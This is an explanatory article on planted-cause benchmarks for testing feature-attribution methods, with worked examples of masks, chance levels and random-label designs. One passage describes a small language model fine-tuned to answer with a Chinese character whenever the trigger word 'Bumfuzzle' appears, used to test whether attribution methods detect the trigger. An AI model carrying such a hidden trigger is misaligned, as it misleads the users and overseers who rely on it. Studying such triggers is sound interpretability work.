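# Planted-cause benchmarks for attribution methods, and what they show about reliability on real data

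## What are attribution methods, and why test them with a planted cause?

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. Developers use them mostly to check whether a model reached its answer for a good reason. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a neural network that learns to detect cancer in X-ray images. Some images come from a general hospital and the rest from a specialised cancer centre, which prints a timestamp in the top-left corner of every image. A much higher proportion of the centre's patients have cancer, so the stamp predicts the diagnosis. A network that relies on the stamp can score well on these images, but it will fail in any hospital that stamps its images differently.

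Developers who suspected the stamp could test for it directly by comparing the network's outputs on the same image with and without it. But nobody can list every such artefact in advance, so developers run an attribution method over the images and hope that a bright spot in the corner will reveal the stamp.

A feature is one part of a model's input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. An attribution method gives each feature a score for its contribution to the model's output. When the input is an image, a saliency map shows these scores as a heat map laid over the picture.

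The developers' hope has some basis. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. Their attribution method highlighted words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" turned out to occur in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. When a method finds the real cause, as it did here, a developer can easily follow up. It is more worrying when a method misses the cause, because a saliency map that wrongly highlights the lungs gives a developer no reason to count timestamps.

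### How the methods produce their scores

The simplest attribution scores are gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes how fast the score for a class changes as each pixel changes slightly, and ranks the pixels by the size of that rate. The rate is the pixel's weight in a linear model, but in a deep network it describes the model only very close to that one image.

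A gradient measures the effect of small changes to the input, so it can miss a feature's influence where the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only thing that affects the output. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by how much that feature changed from the baseline. In the one-feature model, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in output. For any differentiable network, the scores add up to the difference between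 the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output among the input pixels by working backward through the layers. In its basic form, LRP splits each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. For example, a neuron with a share of 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Many rules satisfy that constraint, so LRP is a family of methods.

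*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose output is a set of small maps, each showing how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. The method weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, so a small timestamp might occupy a single cell.

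LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It switches off random selections of words or image patches, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average added contribution over all orders in which features can be revealed. The number of feature combinations doubles with every extra feature, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample. Several common estimators also assume that the features are independent, which is seldom true of real data.

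### The Shapley value for two features

With only two features the calculation fits on one line. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature 1 is then

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\,] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\,]$$

The left bracket is what feature 1 adds when it comes first, and the right bracket is what it adds once feature 2 is known. Swapping the labels gives the value of feature 2, and the two values sum to v({1,2}) − v(∅).

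Lundberg and Lee use a toy sickness score with two symptoms. The score is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with exactly one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. For the patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first (from 0 to 5) and subtracts 3 if it comes after cough (from 5 to 2), so its value is the average, ½ × 5 + ½ × (−3) = 1. Cough also gets 1, and the two values add up to the patient's score of 2. The average hides the fact that each symptom either adds 5 or subtracts 3, and never changes the score by 1.

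Other methods can divide the same output differently even when the arithmetic is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baselines of 0 and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, because the smaller value sets the output. The Shapley calculation gives each feature ½. They write that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

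Listing axioms, or properties that any good attribution must have, does not settle which method to use. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) find four sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods, but they also note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims made for it in 2017. Shapley values have a uniqueness theorem too, so anyone choosing between the two methods on this basis still has to choose between their axioms.

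So even a model that we understand completely has no single correct list of scores, but some lists are wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, yet either would be producing a bad explanation if it highlighted features that the model does not use at all. A test can rely on this shared requirement alone.

### Why natural data has no answer key

A hospital can test a cancer detector by comparing its outputs with recorded diagnoses, but it has no record of which pixels the network used, so it can't check an attribution method the same way. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this a paradox in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026): people want explanations because they lack precise knowledge of how the model behaves, but judging an explanation requires that knowledge. If a saliency map highlights a rib, the network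 may depend on the rib, or the attribution method may be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method.

A popular workaround is to delete the highest-scoring features and measure how far the output falls. But an image with parts deleted is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Zhou and colleagues point out another problem, using a model that answers "yes" whenever at least one of two features is present. When both are present, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so the test marks whichever feature is deleted first as useless. Evaluation is no more settled for language models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies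 that rest on different assumptions, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain why people cannot judge a saliency map by whether it looks right. They distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For attribution methods, faithfulness has the narrower meaning that the scores agree with the model's reliance on each feature, that is, how much the output changes when someone changes that feature. People cannot judge faithfulness by eye because they would have to know already how the model worked, and then they would not need the explanation.

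In the X-ray case, a map that highlights a tumour would look right to a radiologist, but it is false if the network uses the timestamp. The faithful map highlights an otherwise empty corner and would seem wrong to the same radiologist. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that metrics built on prior human knowledge are independent of the model, so they unfairly penalise an explanation when the model works in a way no human would.

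An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights on content words and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

Much of the early evidence for attribution methods concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the bright areas of Grad-CAM maps and compared them with annotators' boxes around the objects. The top-ranked box was wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps on the same network. Grad-CAM is therefore somewhat better at locating objects, but this would be evidence of faithfulness only if the network used the objects and not their surroundings. Lundberg and Lee asked online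 workers to divide the credit in small puzzles such as the sickness score, and found that SHAP matched their answers more closely than competing methods did. Jacovi and Goldberg cite that paper among works that blur the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. This seems a little harsh, because the puzzles were simple enough for the workers to understand the model in full, although nobody can do that with a deep network.

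### How features relate to each other and to the label

Whether an attribution method succeeds depends heavily on how the features hang together, and four terms cover most of what matters.

Two features are correlated when they tend to vary together, as height and shoe size do. They are independent when knowing one doesn't help you predict the other, as with a person's height and the last digit of their phone number. Zhou and colleagues propose making a feature independent of the label by adding a white border to randomly selected images. The border then carries no information about the label, so a method meant to identify what helps the model perform should not highlight it.

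A confounded feature predicts the label only because something else influences both. Ice-cream sales predict drownings because hot weather raises both, so banning ice cream would not prevent drownings. The timestamp is similar, since it predicts cancer only through its association with the hospital that took the image.

A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature. For example, a person can weigh a cat by standing on bathroom scales while holding it, then subtracting their own weight. The person's weight is unrelated to the cat's, but without subtracting it they can infer little about the cat's weight from the reading. Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should highlight suppressors, and the question needs a separate derivation.

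### Planting a cause

One way to check an attribution method is to test it on models simple enough for a person to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Deep networks, the models people most want explained, can't be read this way.

The alternative is to control the data. In an early and rather informal version, Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. On 60 further images, the classifier they trained predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10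 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment measured what the students noticed, but not how much of each explanation fell on the snow.

Zhou and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. To plant a cause in the X-ray data, a tester would assign the labels "cancer" and "healthy" at random, so that nothing in the original images predicts them, and then print a timestamp on every image labelled "cancer". A network trained on these images can do reliably better than chance only by using the stamp. If it does, the tester knows without looking inside the network that it relies on the stamp, and can check what share of an attribution method's total score falls on the area where the stamp does or could appear. The stamp is a single independent cause, meaning one planted feature that decides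 the label and is statistically unrelated to all the others. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a dry run like this with their chosen method before they trust it on a model whose causes nobody planted.

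## How is a planted-cause benchmark built and scored?

In a planted-cause test, the designer chooses a cause, puts it into the data, trains a model, checks that the model uses the cause, runs an attribution method on the model, and scores the method against the planted region. The planted region is the set of features that planting can change.

For example, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) uses geometric shape as the planted cause in a set of images. The six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. Each image has one shape, with a random colour, size, rotation and position, laid over a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background doesn't help predict the class. The test images use different scenes from the training images, so memorising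 the training scenes doesn't help a network classify the test images.

They then trained four networks, all of which classified about 99% of the test images correctly. As with the timestamp, only a network that uses the planted cause could reach that accuracy, although the accuracy doesn't show which of the shape's pixels it uses. They ran ten attribution methods on the networks and compared each saliency map with a mask of the shape's pixels.

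Their main purpose was to test the metrics used on ordinary photographs, which have no mask. One popular metric, Average Drop, dims each pixel according to its attribution and measures how much confidence the network loses. On 1,000 such photographs, a meaningless map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well on this metric as real attribution methods. On the shapes, Average Drop agreed less with the mask than any other metric they tried.

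### Decisions that affect the score

Drawing the mask takes some judgement. In the X-ray example, an empty corner marks an image as healthy, so the mask has to include the corner in both classes. A network may also recognise a shape by the contrast along its edge, which lies partly outside the shape, so *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extends its masks by three pixels on every side. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) leaves shadows out of its masks, but acknowledges that a network could in principle use a shadow to work out an object's shape.

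Testers also have to decide how to process the attributions. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and many methods score each number separately, so the tester has to combine the three scores into one. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of doing this. Negative scores mark features that count against the predicted class. Some testers take their absolute values, and others discard them. Testers commonly score only images that the model classified correctly, so that the model's mistakes do not count against the attribution method.

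### Controlling what else predicts the label

The designer's main task in generating the data is to decide whether anything else varies with the cause. For tables of numbers, the designer can specify the whole distribution and draw the data from it. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released XAI-Bench, a library of such datasets, in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. In its basic setting, every feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of features has the same correlation ρ, which the user can adjust. In the simplest datasets, the label is a weighted sum of the features with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on, so there are several planted causes of different strengths.

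At ρ = 0 the features are independent. As ρ rises, each feature becomes easier to predict from the others. With two features, if we know only the second feature's value, x₂, our best guess for the first is ρx₂, and the remaining variance is 1 − ρ². That is 75% of the original variance at ρ = 0.5 and about 2% at ρ = 0.99.

This affects how XAI-Bench scores a method. One of its metrics, faithfulness, replaces one feature at a time with values that are likely given the other features, and measures how much the model's average output changes. The score is the correlation between those changes and the attributions. On the linear data, most methods scored above 0.9 at ρ = 0. Scores generally fell as ρ rose, and LIME lost as much as 90% of its score at ρ = 0.99. It is hard to say how much of that fall is due to errors in LIME's attributions, because when the other features almost determine the one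 being replaced, replacing it barely changes the output, even if the model gives it a large weight. Liu and colleagues also offer a version that treats the replaced feature as independent of the rest, and they recommend it for questions about what the model does.

A designer can control which things appear together in images without being able to write down the distribution of natural photographs. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them at random positions into scenes from another, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They used ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images of every pairing, so knowing the object doesn't help in guessing the scene. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene, then deleted objects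 or scenes from the images to confirm that each network relied on the part it was trained to classify.

The scene network is a negative control, a model for which the planted feature is useless. A good method should give the dog more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. Yang and Kim score this difference because low attribution in the scene network is weak evidence by itself, since a method that gave every pixel zero would also produce it.

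They can also make the dog correlate with the scene. In one training set every bamboo forest contains a dog and no other scene does, so the dog and the bamboo both predict the label, and the network can use either. When Yang and Kim removed the dog, accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%, so this network seems to have used both. In other training sets they added dogs to more scenes, until all ten had them and the dog no longer helped predict the label.

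Computer graphics allow finer control, because the designer can record which object every pixel belongs to. For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten simple solids of random colour, material, size, shape and position on a plain grey surface. They trained a network to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The question determines which object is the cause, so a different question about the same scene can have a different cause. Because the other objects have random attributes, they should carry little or no information about the sphere's material. But the network probably has to examine them to find the tiny cyan sphere, so they may receive some attribution.

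*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered cartoon birds whose parts correlate with each other. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations occur as species. There are nine tails, so each belongs to five or six species on average, and seeing the tail is enough to rule out most of the others. A network might therefore identify a bird from its tail and beak without using the wings.

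Because of this, Hesse and colleagues measure each part's importance instead of assuming it. For example, they render the same bird again without its beak and record how much the network's score for the species falls. They also include birds with missing parts in the training data so that such images are not new to the network.

### Models with known behaviour

For the tabular tests in XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues set each network's weights by hand instead of training it, which avoids the problem of not knowing what a network has learned. The simplest network multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. If a feature has the value 2 and the weight 3, setting it to zero lowers the output by 6, so its correct attribution is 6. In other networks, one feature cancels another or changes the other's weight. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software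 checks one function. Correlated features can't lead such a network to rely on the wrong one, because its weights never depended on the data.

These tests also helped to find a fault in Captum, a popular software library. One of the networks has features that cannot affect its prediction, so they should receive no attribution. When Lee and colleagues ran Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input, it gave these features a lot of attribution. The average error was 62.9 on a scale where 0 is perfect. They traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and it fell to 0 once they corrected the step. On a trained network, it would have been much harder to tell that the software was wrong.

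XAI-Units also includes trained image networks. In its balanced image set, every shape appears equally often on every background, while in the imbalanced set some shapes appear more often on particular backgrounds. For a convolutional network, three attribution methods placed about 95% of their attribution on the shape with balanced backgrounds, but only about half with imbalanced ones. Lee and colleagues say this drop occurred because the network had learned to use the background. If they are right, the methods that gave the background a large share were faithful to the network, and the mask of the shape was no longer the correct ground truth.

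For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Removing words one at a time and recording the change in output scored a perfect 1.0 at identifying the trigger, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.04. But this version of the model had lost much of its general ability, and no method scored above 0.08 on a version that had kept its general ability.

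### Scoring formulas

The simplest score is the attribution share, which is the part of the total absolute attribution that falls inside the planted region R. If feature i has attribution aᵢ, then

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |a_i|}{\sum_{i} |a_i|}$$

The absolute values stop positive and negative scores from cancelling. A share of 1 means all the attribution is inside the region, and 0 means none is.

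Other scores start by applying a threshold, which turns the map into a set H of highlighted pixels. With |H| for the number of pixels in H, three common scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|}$$

Precision is the fraction of highlighted pixels that lie in the planted region. Recall is the fraction of the region that the method highlights. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the region, divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the region has 500 pixels and a method highlights 500 pixels, of which 300 are in the region. Precision and recall are both 60%, and IoU is 300 ÷ 700, or about 43%.

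Arras and colleagues object to IoU because it favours maps that cover the whole object, although a network may need only part of it. If a network recognises a square by one corner, a faithful map highlights only that corner. If the corner contains 100 of the square's 500 pixels, the map would have a share and a precision of 100% but an IoU of only 20%. Instead of choosing a threshold, they suggest highlighting the highest-scoring pixels, exactly as many as the region contains, which makes precision and recall equal.

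### What a random map would score

A share of 40% might be excellent or worse than useless, depending on the size of the region. Imagine a method that gives each of an image's n pixels a random score from the same distribution. The pixels' shares of the total add up to 1, and no pixel has an advantage over any other, so each pixel's expected share is 1/n. A region of k pixels therefore has an expected share of

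$$k \times \frac{1}{n} = \frac{k}{n}$$

which is the fraction of the image that the region covers.

If the region covers 5% of the image, random attributions have an average share of 5%, so a method with a share of 40% does 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8 times as well as chance. If the region covered half the image, the same 40% would be below chance. The highest possible multiple of chance also depends on the area. A perfect method reaches 20 times chance on a region of 5%, but only twice chance on a region of 50%. It's therefore best to report both the share and the area.

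The chance level also matters when testers compare groups of images. Arras and colleagues found that the average share for plain gradients rose from 0.49 to 0.82 when they kept only questions about large, mostly visible objects. They suggest that these questions are easier for the network, which may well be the main reason. But larger objects also have larger masks, so a random map's share would also have risen.

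Each metric has its own chance level. For randomly highlighted pixels, the expected precision is the region's fraction of the image, and the expected recall is the fraction of the image that the method highlights. Domeniconi and colleagues use cosine similarity, which treats the map and the mask as vectors (long lists of numbers) and measures how close their directions are. A map with the same value everywhere scores the square root of the region's fraction of the image. For a region of 5% that is 0.22, which could easily be mistaken for weak success. Liu and colleagues included random attributions in their comparison, and on one dataset these scored 0.002 for faithfulness, while the best method scored 0.80. On monotonicity, another of their metrics, random attributions scored 0.53 and the best method only 0.56.

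Beating random pixels is weak evidence that an attribution method works, because real saliency maps have patterns of their own. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the centre of a natural photograph does well at locating objects, since photographers tend to put their subject there. If a designer always planted the cause in the centre, a method that favoured the centre would beat random pixels without responding to the model at all. Planting the cause at random positions removes that advantage.

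### Attribution on the wrong object

Thresholds can hide serious errors. Suppose an image of 10,000 pixels contains a planted object of 500 pixels and an irrelevant object of 1,250 pixels. A method gives each pixel of the planted object a score of 1, each pixel of the irrelevant object 0.4, and the background 0. Both objects then have a total attribution of 500, so only 50% of the attribution is on the planted object. But if a tester highlights all pixels above half the maximum score, they will highlight only the planted object, and precision, recall and IoU will all be 100%. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.3, the irrelevant object is highlighted too, and IoU drops to 500 ÷ 1,750, or 29%.

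Hesse and colleagues apply a threshold to whole parts of the bird, counting a part as important if it holds at least a certain percentage of the attribution. They also lower a method's score for marking parts whose removal makes little difference to the network, so that a method can't do well by marking everything as important. They choose the percentage that best balances the two kinds of error.

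An attribution share needs no threshold, but it doesn't show where the rest of the attribution went. Arras and colleagues measured the share on the object in question and also the share on all objects together. Subtracting one from the other gives the share on the wrong objects, and whatever is left fell on the background:

| Method | Object in question | Other objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
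| LRP | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and kept the one that scored highest against the mask. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with an average-colour baseline, but only 0.27 with the black baseline that its inventors used. Developers working with real data have no mask, so they can't choose a variant by its score.

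Integrated Gradients put almost no attribution on the background, so it would score 0.97 on a test that counted attribution to any object, slightly above LRP's 0.96. When only the object the question is about counts, LRP scores 0.85 and Integrated Gradients 0.71. Some of the attribution on other objects may be faithful, since the network had to tell them apart from the one in the question, and the mask alone can't separate faithful attribution from the method's mistakes.

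## How can we know that the model uses the planted cause?

The designer of a planted-cause test knows what determines the label in the data, but may not know what the trained model relies on. Suppose a tester prints a timestamp on every cancer X-ray and no others, without changing the diagnoses, and every tumour is easy to see. The tumour and the stamp then both predict the label perfectly. One network could rely on the tumour, another on the stamp and a third on both, and all three could classify every image correctly. A saliency map that highlights only the tumour would be faithful to the first network but wrong about the second.

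This is an instance of the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001. In this setting, it means that many models of the same kind can be equally accurate while using different information (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023, *AttributionLab*). High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network predicts the label in the way the designer intended.

### Dogs, birds and their backgrounds

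This problem has already undermined one well-known test. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto photographs of sky and dogs onto photographs of bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the two animals apart. When they showed the network new backgrounds with no animals, it still chose the animal associated with the background 97% of the time. They concluded that it had learned the false association. Their ideal answer key was a mask that gives all the attribution to the background and none to the animal.

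Thirteen of the 15 attribution methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against this mask on a measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical and a random map scores almost 0. The other two scored below 0.08. Against a second, more lenient mask, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. But the second mask was the first one weighted by the attribution for the same background without the dog, so a method could score well by producing a similar background pattern with and without the dog, even if that pattern wasn't faithful. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 on the first mask and 0.98 on the second.

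The bigger difficulty is that 97% accuracy on backgrounds alone shows only that the background is enough for the network to answer correctly, and the animal might be enough too. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, and it was highly accurate when given the background alone, the animal alone or both. A faithful map for such a network could well attribute some of the prediction to the animal, which would be an error according to the answer key.

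Zhou and colleagues tested their own network, which could differ from the original one because of the Rashomon effect, so they did not show that the original network used the animals. They showed that the data do not force a network to ignore the animals, as the answer key required. The original result still has some value, because the network could certainly use the background, and most of the methods gave the background substantial attribution. The design also stayed in use. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) followed it to build a model with a known spurious correlation for comparing methods.

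Cutting an object out of an image, as Yang and Kim did with the dog in the bamboo forest, does not reliably show which part of the image a network uses. Zhou and colleagues object that the network may have lost accuracy only because images with missing pieces were unfamiliar to it. The hole also keeps the dog's outline, so if a network recognises that outline, the "background" still contains information about the dog.

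### Making the planted cause necessary

Zhou and colleagues avoid these difficulties by changing the labels before they plant anything. With two classes, they keep each image's original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the mark according to the new label. The random labels in the X-ray example are one case of this.

Now consider a classifier that ignores the mark. Let q be the fraction of images on which its answer matches the original label. On those images it is right with probability r, because that is the chance that the label survived. On the rest it is right only if the label was flipped, which has probability 1 − r. Its expected accuracy is therefore

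$$q\,r + (1-q)(1-r) \;\le\; \max(r,\,1-r)$$

The left side is a weighted average of r and 1 − r, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. At r = 0.8, a perfect radiologist who ignored the stamps would score 80%, and one who was right about 90% of the original diagnoses would score 74%. At r = 0.1, the best strategy that ignores the stamps is to give the opposite of the correct diagnosis, which scores 90%. At r = 0.5, q drops out, so every classifier that ignores the stamps scores 50%, however accurate its diagnoses are. With more than two classes, the tester chooses a probability for each new label given each old one, and the bound is the largest of these probabilities.

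A network whose expected accuracy exceeds the bound must be using the mark. How much it uses the mark is a different matter. At r = 0.8, a perfectly accurate network might read the stamp every time, or it might combine the stamp with the medical evidence. Zhou and colleagues say that no standard definition fixes the right attribution share in such cases, but they derive a range from the Shapley value. Let a(O) be the accuracy available from the original image without the mark, which is at most r. Accuracy is 0.5 with no features and 1 with the mark, whether or not the rest of the image is available. The mark's Shapley value, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is

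$$\frac{\tfrac12\,[(1-0.5)+(1-a(O))]}{0.5} = 1.5 - a(O) \;\ge\; 1.5 - r$$

The mark's share should therefore be 1 at r = 0.5, at least 0.7 at r = 0.8, and at least 0.5 at r = 1.

In the last case, r = 1, the labels are unchanged, so a network could classify every image correctly without using the mark. A faithful method would then give the mark no credit, but the formula still gives it half. Zhou and colleagues calculate the accuracy available from the mark by grouping images that have the same mark. All the images in a group have the same label, so the calculation credits the mark for predicting the label even if the network ignores it. The researchers call this result "somewhat counter-intuitive" and leave open whether it is reasonable. Random labels (r = 0.5) avoid the problem because a nearly perfect network has almost nothing to use except the mark.

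### Ruling out luck

The bound applies to expected accuracy, and a network that ignores the mark can beat it by luck on a finite test set. If the bound is p\* and there are N test images, the probability that such a network gets n or more right is at most

$$\sum_{k=n}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, (p^*)^k (1-p^*)^{N-k}$$

This is the chance of at least n heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p\*. Zhou and colleagues used pairs of bird species with 100 test images of each, so N = 200. With random labels, p\* = 0.5, so a network that ignores the mark should get about 100 right, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.

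| Correct out of 200 | Accuracy | Chance of doing this well without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 55% | about 9% |
| 120 | 60% | about 0.3% |
| 130 | 65% | about 1 in 75,000 |
| 190 | 95% | about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

An accuracy of 60% would be convincing evidence that a single network uses the mark, but weaker evidence if that network was the best of many. Among 100 independent networks that did not use the mark, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one reached 60%. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with random labels and scored attribution methods only on the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. Luck can't plausibly explain accuracy that high, although other parts of the image may still slightly influence a network that makes a few errors.

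### When a missing mark is the cause

The tester also has to decide where a faithful method could put its attribution. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a watermark that appears on the top edge of positive images and on the bottom edge of negative ones. The network may have learned to use only the top edge and to output "negative" when there is no watermark there. A faithful map for a negative image would then highlight the empty top edge, and a tester who expected it to highlight the watermark at the bottom would mark it wrong.

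Their solution is to use the union of all the regions that planting could have changed in any image of any class, which in this example means both edges. The rule matters most when only one class gets a mark, as with the timestamp, because a key based on visible marks would be empty for the other class. Zhou and colleagues say that Yang and Kim, as well as Adebayo and colleagues, often overlooked this and counted only the region changed for the class in question.

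The union must also cover every position where a mark might appear. When Zhou and colleagues placed a watermark at a random spot within a rectangle, the whole rectangle became the planted region. A larger region raises the score of a random map. If a shape could appear anywhere in the image, as in the tests by Domeniconi and colleagues, applying the rule strictly would make the entire image the planted region, and every method would get a share of 1. Confining the mark to a moderate area is a compromise that lets its position vary while keeping the union informative.

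We can safely count attribution outside the union as an error, because nothing there can account for accuracy above the bound. But the union doesn't show which pixels inside it the network uses. For example, the network might use a whole timestamp or only its first digit.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this gap with a small experiment. They drew two training images, one for each class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top-left edge; the second had a circle in the centre and another near the lower-right edge. A network trained on the pair classified both correctly. They then made two copies of each image, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central objects, no better than guessing. They concluded that it had ignored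 the central objects completely.

This experiment used only one training image per class, so it shows that such a thing can happen but not how often. The split images were also new to the network, so the objection to cutting dogs out of forests applies here too. The result undermines some scores more than others. Because the edge objects lie inside the planted region, a faithful map could still have an attribution share of 1, although its recall would be low. Zhang and colleagues list the work of Zhou and colleagues among tests that cannot guarantee that the network uses the intended features. This seems too strong for the random-label version, which guarantees that an accurate network uses something in the region, but not that it uses the whole region.

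Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand so that they would know the role of every pixel, as Lee and colleagues later did for their tabular tests. In the main task, each image has four coloured patches on a dark grey background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. Its first layers contain a detector for each colour. The detector checks a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, and each check gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other whole number. The detector adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces any negative total with zero, so it outputs 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers add up these outputs to count the pixels of each colour, and a final step converts the counts into probabilities.

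The answer key follows from the arithmetic. Each pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, so its correct value is +1. Each pixel of a rival colour lowers that probability and gets −1, while background pixels get 0. The key therefore tests whether a method can distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, which a mask of a single planted object can't test.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately built a flaw into the network. If an input contains a colour that is neither the background nor a patch colour, extra channels with random connections switch on and disturb the counts. This imitates the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs.

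They scored each method by F₁, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and set the pass mark at 0.5. This is fairly low, since a method with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.9 would just pass with almost two-thirds of its attribution in the wrong place.

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | When positive and negative scores counted alike | On positive or negative pixels separately |
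| LIME | With two programs for dividing the image into patches | With a third such program |
| Integrated Gradients | With the true background colour as baseline | With a black baseline |
| Occlusion | With the true background colour as the cover | With a black cover |
| Grad-CAM, ExPerturb and IBA | On positive pixels, with a blurred answer key | Not tested on negative pixels |

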